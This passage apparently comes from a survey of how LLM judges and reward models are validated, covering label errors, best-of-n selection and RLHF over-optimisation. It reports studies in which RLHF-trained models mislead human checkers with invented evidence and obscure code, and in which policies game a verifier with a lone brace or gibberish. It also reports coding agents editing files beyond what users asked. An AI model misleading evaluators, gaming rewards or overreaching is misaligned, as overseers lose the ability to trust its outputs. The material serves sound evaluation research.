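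All seven judges detected broader claims more often than stronger ones, with average sensitivities of 38.3% and 26.2%. They detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. Scope and strength edits changed sentence length by similar amounts, with medians of 5.0% and 5.3%, so edit size is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who used one of these judges to check scientific summaries could expect it to miss many cases where a hedge had been dropped.

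Some of the missed edits may be less serious than they seem, because a judge can detect that a claim has become stronger and still give the same verdict if the change is too small to cross the cutoff. The edits also test only for overclaiming, and a judge that fails to detect a missing "may" might still detect a harmful answer. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

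The preprint also claims more than its experiments show. Its abstract reports that instructions to be accurate affect scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body says that the team did not run this experiment. The paper suggests that researchers missed the judges' low sensitivity because surface features predict so many of the labels in public test sets. The team did not test this explanation either, since none of those sets identifies pairs that differ only in a claim's scope or strength.

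## Labels on which the humans are wrong

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a question about killing dandelions with vinegar. The first is "Household vinegar kills any weed, roots and all." The second is "Vinegar burns off the leaves, but dandelions will probably grow back." The second is right, but eight in ten annotators prefer the first because it sounds more certain. Only one answer is defensible, since what vinegar does to a dandelion is a matter of fact.

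Hiring more annotators would make this label worse, because a single annotator picks the right answer 20% of the time, while a majority of eleven picks it only about 1% of the time. The table compares two sets of labels in which annotators are right 80% of the time on average. In the set with random errors, each annotator has a 20% chance of making a mistake on each item. In the set with shared errors, annotators are always right on three-quarters of the items, but 80% of them make the same mistake on the rest.

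| Annotators per item | Correct labels, random errors | Correct labels, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 75.3% |

Majority votes nearly eliminate the random errors but reinforce the shared ones. Two annotators agree on 68% of items when errors are random and on 92% when they are shared, so high agreement makes the labels that extra votes cannot correct look more reliable.

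### How accuracy can favour the worse evaluator

Suppose a developer has 400 hard items, and the labels are correct on 75% of them. Evaluator A is correct on 95% of the items, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. Evaluator B, which the developer trained on similar labels, matches the label on 90% of items, whether or not the label is right.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
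| Matches where the label is right (300 items) | 285 | 270 |
| Matches where the label is wrong (100 items) | 5 | 90 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 72.5% | 90% |
| Share of items judged correctly | 95% | 70% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would pick B. Even a perfect evaluator would score only 75%.

Wrong labels cause this reversal only when an evaluator's errors are correlated with the annotators'. If the errors are independent, the evaluator's expected accuracy here is 0.25 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the probability that it is correct. Wrong labels would then halve the differences between evaluators but still rank the evaluators correctly. B would score 60%, and it gets the other 30 points by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

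Simulations that add random errors cannot detect this problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares the safety of models across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings stayed stable, with average rank correlations of 0.933 to 0.975. *XL-SafetyBench* notes that this stability does not rule out systematic bias.

### Confident wording

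Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that annotators miss more errors in confident text. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and had crowdworkers mark the errors in the responses. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also judged that cautious responses had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own labels are not completely unbiased.

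A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since better responses may also sound more assertive.

Asking annotators about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor first impression probably affected their answers to the other questions.

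### Persuasive answers and short time limits

A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured people's errors against known correct answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people, or an automated substitute for them, rate highly. The team compared small models before and after this training on two tasks. For reading comprehension, 35 annotators had three minutes to decide which of a model's answers were right, each chosen from two options about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Correct decisions earned a bonus.

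| Task and training signal | Annotators' errors before | Errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the annotators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The reading models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests an annotator wrote.

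Because 58.5% of the labels were wrong, reversing every label would have made the set more accurate. A perfect evaluator would have scored 41.5% against the original labels.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the study's main claim. They found that the study's training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The lead researcher on the original study replied that the missing text was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

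The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it has less effect on the evidence about labels. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and the annotators' error rates of 31% to 43% before RLHF do not depend on the disputed training step. The annotators were motivated and had relevant experience, although three minutes is very little time for such a long passage.

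### Labels based on correct answers

*JudgeBench* avoids mistaken human judgements by taking its labels from questions with known answers. It argues that crowdworkers short of time may favour a plausible or longer response over a correct one when the question is hard. Its 350 pairs come from difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, and the label marks the correct one. Because the same model wrote both responses, style is a weaker clue than it would be in a pair from two models.

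GPT-4o picked the correct response on 56.6% of pairs with one of the better prompts of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, reached 80.9% at its highest setting. Both models are now old. The benchmark counts a judge as wrong if its verdict changes with the order of the responses, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25%.

The results also depend on which model wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on a second set it had written itself. A judge can therefore score low partly because it is facing its own characteristic mistakes.

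Checkable answers can be mislabelled too. The automatic checkers sometimes rejected correct answers because of their formatting, so the team had another language model check the solutions and discarded responses on which the model and the checkers disagreed. A more serious limitation is that most requests for advice have no checkable answer, unlike examination questions, mathematics and code. An evaluator that recognises the right answer to a physics question may still be poor at judging whether a reply to a grieving user is kind.

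### When the evaluator may know more than the annotator

As models improve, a mismatch with a human label is more likely to be the annotator's mistake. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by comparing two judges, JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 990 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, a set of tests for false statements. Without seeing the original labels, people re-examined every item on which either judge had contradicted the label, along with a sample of items on which both had matched it. On the disputed items, their judgments matched GPT-6's more often than the original labels did, by 1.7 and 3.3 points of accuracy in two comparisons. The original labels had therefore slightly understated GPT-6's advantage over JEV.

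Rechecking only the items on which one evaluator contradicts the label can leave that evaluator's accuracy overstated. Suppose the developer asks experts to recheck only the 40 items on which B contradicts the label. They find 10 wrong labels, which raises B's measured accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, although B judges only 70% of items correctly. The experts never see the 90 wrong labels that B's judgments match. If they also recheck the items on which A contradicts the label, they find nearly all of those, and B's measured accuracy falls to about 71%.

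This works only if the two evaluators make different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, LLM judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A second judge of this kind would miss many of the first one's errors. Disagreement between the judges was still useful, because people also disagreed more often on those answers.

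A model can be better than people at a task and still be worse at grading it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had models grade students' mathematical reasoning. Human graders gave exactly the same mark 82.0% of the time and had no severe disagreements, while every model fell well short of reliable grading. In 26 of the judge errors that the researchers analysed (about 41%), the judge misjudged how severely to treat a mistake. Judges often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there, whereas people followed the marking scheme. A developer who replaced the human labels with the models' because the models were better at mathematics would have made the labels less accurate.

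### Annotators who misread the rubric

Annotators can also be wrong about the rules they are supposed to apply. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studied whether coding agents do more than users ask. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, and a judge checks whether the agent changes any files. An annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts reviewed ten cases and agreed with the judge on seven, for a kappa of 0.44. The judge's precision, weighted to represent all 300 audits in the scenario, was 0.55.

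In all three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, and the annotator did not think this counted. But the rubric covers "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering" and makes no exception for harmless edits. Lim and Neo therefore treat the labels as wrong and keep the strict rubric.

The wording of the rubric supports them, but the choice of reading greatly affects the results. The judge flagged 52 of the 300 audits. At a precision of 0.55, only about 29 of these would count under the annotator's reading, although ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The annotator's reading may be closer to what some people mean by an overeager agent. A developer who wants to measure harmful overreach would have to revise the rubric and validate the judge again.

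When a judge and a person disagree, the judge can be the one that departs from the labeling rules. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person rechecked 521 fields from bibliography entries, following a guideline that counts related entry types as partial matches. The judge gave a stricter label to 44 fields that the person called partial matches, and the reverse happened once. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's on this sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, partly because a simple text comparison had already settled 94.1% of all fields.

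In both studies, the researchers could not tell from a low agreement figure whether the annotator or the judge had made the mistake, so they had to read the disputed items alongside the written rule. Researchers who do this only after seeing the results may be too ready to blame the annotator, so it is safer for someone else to settle the disputes without knowing which verdict came from the judge.

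### Judges asked a different question

The judge and the annotators may both answer their question correctly and still not measure what a study claims to measure. Rodrigues (2026) describes such a case from his own work in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. He set up teams of three AI agents to plan trips, with one agent given the wrong destination. An earlier preprint reported that sharing every agent's messages with its teammates raised the rate of false statements from 0.492 to 0.658, and concluded that the error was spreading.

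An agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has reported an error without repeating it as fact. The preprint's judge may have counted such reports as false statements, but Rodrigues could not check because those runs had not saved the agents' full outputs. He rescored 1,832 outputs from a later, unpublished version of the study instead. There, the original judge had flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. Three new LLM judges separated values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to another source. The table gives the average share of facts affected:

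| | No messages shared | All messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last change runs from −0.046 to +0.004, so the data show no increase in false assertions. None of the 50 outputs from the misinformed agent's teammates asserted the wrong destination, and 49 attributed it to someone else. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the error had spread.

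Validation against human labels would have missed this problem if the annotators had answered the same question as the original judge. They would have flagged the same sentences, and the judge could have scored close to 100%. The mistake also biased the comparison, because agents that see more of each other's messages have more errors to report.

Human annotators have not yet labeled the 120 outputs set aside to check the new result. In a later experiment with two Claude judges, false assertions fell by 0.051 when an assertion counted only if both judges found it, but rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough.

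A judge can also look worse than it is when it and the annotators follow different labeling rules. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studies "mirages", in which a model answers as if nothing were wrong with an image it cannot properly use. One judge counted unreadable responses as mirages, while the annotators had a separate label for them. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.628 but rose to 0.837 when the researchers applied the judge's rule to the human labels.

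The difference in rules may also have affected the ranking of models. People found mirages in 39.4% of the original model's responses and 22.4% of those from one retrained version, but this judge's rate was higher for the retrained version. That could happen if the retrained version produced more unreadable text. A developer should define a mirage before assessing the judge's accuracy.

### Expert labels

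Experts make fewer factual errors than crowdworkers, but they are expensive, so researchers often have them label only a sample. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, had three legal experts grade each response to at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain. It then chose the LLM judge whose scores correlated best with theirs. This method is sound if the sample is representative and the experts do not share a mistake. If they do share one, the method can favour a judge that makes the same mistake, just as accuracy favours evaluator B.

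Using a model to extend expert labels raises again the problem of whether a model's scores can be trusted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) includes a test of code quality on 54 folders of code, but people scored only 15 of them. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to label the other 39. They acknowledge that most of this test measures agreement with another model, and say the alternative was no benchmark at all. A model with an average difference of 0.3 could still make large errors on one kind of code. Developers who extend labels this way should at least report results on the human-scored folders separately.

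Experts also disagree, as the mathematics graders did on 18% of marks. Their errors are harder to find than a crowdworker's, since few people are qualified to check them. It may be more useful to give annotators more time, access to sources and the means to run tests, and to have experts check the items on which evaluators disagree. Experts should also check a random sample of the rest, because annotators and evaluators can all make the same mistake.

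### When preference is the standard

One objection is that people cannot be wrong about what they prefer. If a company wants to know which of two writing styles its customers prefer, the customers' choices define the right answer. An annotator can still click the wrong button, and the sample of annotators may not represent the customers, but no expert could overrule a considered choice. Evaluator B would then be better, because it correctly predicts people's choices 90% of the time.

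The objection is correct for such uses, but many preferences depend on factual beliefs. Most annotators who chose the confident answer about vinegar presumably did so because they thought the vinegar would get rid of the dandelions. They would change their minds after seeing the weeds grow back, but not after merely rereading the answers. Their votes are valid evidence of which answer people choose on first reading, but poor evidence of which answer helps them.

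*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how a judge perceives the qualities of two responses, such as detail or correctness, from how much weight it gives each quality. In a small study of 23 cases, seven people agreed on 92.3% of comparisons of individual qualities but only 62.1% of overall choices. Human labels can set the standard for weights, since someone who values brevity over detail is not making a mistake. But they can't set the standard for perceiving factual accuracy, because a response can be false even if every annotator believes it.

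When two LLM judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues used reference labels to fit new weights on the qualities for each judge, which raised average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. But if the labels came from people who had missed factual errors, the same procedure would give accuracy too little weight. A developer who wants an evaluator to reflect people's informed preferences could check the facts and tell annotators about any errors before they choose.

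## From accuracy on fixed pairs to choosing and training responses

The responses in a test set are written before the evaluator grades them, so its verdicts do not affect them. But developers also use evaluators to choose which response a user will read, or which responses a model should learn to write. The evaluator then grades responses that nobody has labelled, and a mistake that is rare in the test set can become common in the output.

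### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a model writes *n* responses to one prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call the model that writes the responses the policy. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by the recovery rate, which is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the evaluator captures:

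recovery = (average quality of the evaluator's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

Suppose four responses to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average quality of 0.74. An evaluator that picks the first response has a recovery of 100%. One that gives all four the same score leaves the developer to choose at random, so its expected recovery is 0%. One that picks the second-best response has a recovery of −27%, which is worse than chance.

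### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often check an evaluator that scores single responses by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole test set. A high correlation can be useless for selection, as in this invented example:

| Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, response 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy question, response 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
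| Hard question, response 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard question, response 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse response to each question. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the difference between the easy question and the hard one, which does not help in choosing between two responses to the same question.

Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses. Three came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model (one with different instructions) and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg used a quality score that came with the data as the reference instead of collecting new human votes.

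GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference.

Ties added to the problem because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and so tied on 66.5% of pairs. It agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie, but this agreement rate falls to 55.2% if each of GPT-5's ties counts as a coin toss. Some accuracy figures leave ties out, but selecting a response still requires a choice when scores are tied.

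A smaller pilot drew all the candidates from one model, as is more usual. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four responses only 27.4% of the time and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot used 24 prompts, and its reference labels came from another model, GPT-5.2. It shows that a judge can have a respectable overall correlation and still select almost at random, but it is too small to show how common this is.

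Landesberg also compared five judges on about 500 of the main study's prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. But overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, so a developer who used it only to choose a judge would have chosen well here. It is less useful for deciding whether that judge is good enough. Adjusting the judges' scores to fit the reference better raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the adjustment never reversed the order of two scores and so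 could hardly affect which response came first.

Accuracy on pairs avoids the problem in the invented example because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. But easy pairs can still inflate accuracy, as they did on MT-Bench. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the judge's agreement with the reference on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%.

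### Comparing candidates directly

Asking the judge which of two responses is better, instead of scoring each separately, reduces ties. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could often distinguish two responses even when its scores were too coarse to show the difference. When the separate scores had tied but one response was better according to the reference, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

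The advantage is less certain with more than two candidates. With four responses, comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge, while scoring each response separately takes four. Comparing takes even more calls if the developer also reverses the order of each pair. In a stricter test that accounted for the amount of text processed, comparing every pair did worse than scoring responses separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. A developer should therefore test the judge with the same number of candidates it will evaluate in use.

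### Reward models that select well

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice for best-of-n selection, because a model that ranks every pair correctly gives the best response the highest score. Accuracy is therefore a sensible measure for this use if the test pairs resemble the responses being compared.

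The strongest evidence that it works in practice comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The labels depend mostly on correctness checks, such as programs that test whether a response follows an instruction, rather than preference votes.

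The team had an 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and general chat. They then had 113 reward models choose among the responses. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of the responses it chose. Scores on the factual accuracy subset predicted performance best, and scores on the mathematics subset were especially informative about performance on mathematics and coding tasks.

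As with rankings of whole systems, a correlation this high is easier to reach when the candidates vary widely in quality, as these reward models did. The correlation is good evidence that developers can use the benchmark to avoid poor reward models, but weaker evidence that a lead of one or two points matters.

### How selection and training find an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and that the evaluator gives these responses the highest scores of all. Among 500 labelled pairs of the policy's responses, about 10 would contain one. Even if the evaluator got all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. But best-of-n selection keeps whatever scores highest, so the chance of picking a response with an invented citation grows with the number of candidates:

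| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking an invented citation | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

Over-optimisation occurs when pursuing a higher score lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested for it by having reward models choose among up to 32 responses to prompts with checkable answers. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but also that one scores too highly because of a weakness in the reward model. Many of the reward models over-optimised on programming tasks.

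Low accuracy would have been some warning in this case. When Frick and colleagues paired correct programs with incorrect ones, two of the reward models scored the correct program higher in only 49% and 44% of the pairs. A baseline that apparently scores responses by length did so in 31%.

Unlike selection, training changes what the policy writes. In RLHF, the policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

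Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. If λ sets the strength of this penalty, the policy that maximises the average score after the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score / λ)

Suppose that the responses with invented citations score three points higher than all others. With λ = 1, training multiplies their weight by about 20, and their share of the policy's output rises from 1% to 17%. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.5, their share rises to 80%. The evaluator's accuracy on the original test set stays the same because the responses in that set predate training.

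### Accuracy and the resulting policy

Testing systematically whether accuracy predicts the result of optimisation requires many reward models and a way to measure true quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of human votes by using one reward model as the standard for another. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each model served in turn as the standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs of standard and substitute.

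For each combination, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the standard on pairs from RewardBench. They then optimised a policy for the substitute and graded its responses by the standard. They expressed the policy's gain as a share of the gain from optimising for the standard itself, a measure similar to the recovery rate.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, although these correlations are moderate. Its more important finding is that reward models with similar accuracies could lead to quite different results. A developer could use accuracy to reject a poor reward model but would have trouble using it to choose between two decent ones.

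Wen and colleagues also looked for better test sets. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model more often compares good responses.

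### Random errors and exploitable errors

The paper's theoretical model explains how much over-optimisation a given accuracy should lead to if the evaluator's errors are random. It treats each score as the true quality plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. High-scoring responses then tend to have positive noise, so part of any gain in score is an illusion. Wen and colleagues solved the equations numerically, but they simplify to

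real share of a gain in score = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of a gain in score | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% |

When an evaluator is 70% accurate, a one-point rise in a policy's score means that its responses improve by about a third of a point on average. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so more selection never lowers it.

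The experiments did not always fit this model. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, quality fell under nearly every substitute, although some of the accuracies were similar. Like the evaluator's preference for invented citations, the errors in the second case must have been more systematic than random noise.

### Correct rankings with scores that are too close

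Training can also fail when the reward model makes no ranking errors. Suppose such a model gives one response a score of 1 and another a score of 0. Multiplying every score by 0.001 leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%. But the training algorithm adjusts the policy according to how far each score is from the average, and that distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0005. The penalty for moving away from the original policy is unchanged, so it now outweighs the scores.

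Razin and colleagues describe this in terms of reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. Multiplying the scores by 0.001 divides the variance by a million. Their first theorem says that the time training needs to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / ∛(reward variance)

so this minimum time becomes 100 times as long.

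Developers normally rescale scores before training, which would undo the multiplication. Rescaling does not help if the only large score differences involve responses that the policy rarely writes. Suppose that a policy asked about weeds nearly always recommends boiling water or cold water, and a reward model gives boiling water 0.501, cold water 0.500 and gibberish −1. The reward model ranks all three correctly and uses a wide range of scores, but the gap between the policy's two usual answers is only 0.001, which is too small to teach the policy much.

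Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better for some policies and another for others, even if the policies start out equally good. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, provided it scores one very good response far above all the others.

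### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth, artificial one kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together. The table shows three of the six and the true measure itself, after rescaling:

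| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true measure.

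Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which is unlike any that developers would normally build. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. The policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and further training could make them worse. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench. The best reward model depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance, and training with it produced the largest increase in the rewards it assigned. These gains did not carry over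 to true quality because the model was inaccurate.

### Rules and models as training signals

Rule-based and model-based evaluators tend to fail differently in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares them on mathematics problems with known answers. The evaluator, called a verifier in the paper, decides whether a response's final answer matches the known one. This task is narrower than choosing the better of two responses, but it lets researchers compare accuracy on fixed data directly with the results of training.

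GPT-4o labelled 8,000 responses, and two people checked a sample of 1,000. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.93. When the rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on one difficult dataset. For example, a rule may reject "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours". The verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers as the models writing the responses became stronger.

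Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck the answers a rule had rejected. They tried the model with and without fine-tuning for verification, and used each version to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The table's precision and recall figures cover only the answers the rule had rejected. Precision is the share of the model's acceptances that were right, and recall is the share of correct answers it accepted. The last column gives the trained policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

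| Verifier used in training | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rule and original model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rule and fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The policy had scored 41.0 before training, so even the rule alone was a useful training signal. Adding the original model to the rule improved the result by 2.3 points. The fine-tuned model was more accurate on the fixed data, but adding it barely improved the result over the rule alone. After about 450 rounds of training, the policy's reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both as correct.

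An accuracy figure counts rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equal errors, but they affect training differently. If a rule rejects the correct answer "180 minutes", the policy can still earn the reward by writing "3 hours". If a model accepts an opening brace as an answer, the policy can earn the reward without doing any mathematics, and training makes it produce more of whatever earns a reward.

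### Testing a verifier against attacks

A developer can look for such weaknesses before training. Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 471 problems with 13 types of deceptive answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and phrases asserting that the answer is correct. Fine-tuning raised the small model's error rate on these phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%, though it improved accuracy on ordinary answers.

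The original model also accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy never learned to exploit this. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a verifier that wasn't exploited in one training run could still be exploited by a stronger policy.

A verifier can be both accurate and resistant to attack. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78 on the answers the rule had not accepted. In the paper's main results, no type of attack fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They recommend using a rule where it accepts nearly all correct answers, and otherwise adding a model of this kind.

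### Benchmark scores and training results

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts the results of PPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy from the Tulu 3 family with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before PPO. The weakest reward models on the benchmark tended to produce weaker policies. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained on the same preference data by another method.

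This held only if the reward model and the policy descended from the same fine-tuned model. The Tulu policy and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were fine-tuned differently. Reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they were among the top scorers on RewardBench 2. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

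Wen and colleagues could not have observed the effect of lineage, because their policy and all ten of their reward models came from the same version of Llama. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Human votes on trained models

All of these training experiments used automated measures of quality, whereas Frick and colleagues used human judgments. They trained a language model with each of several reward models, put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected visitors' votes. They then compared the votes with the reward models' scores on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 models, and 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Its 12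 measures include accuracy, the correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking, and the quality of best-of-n picks.

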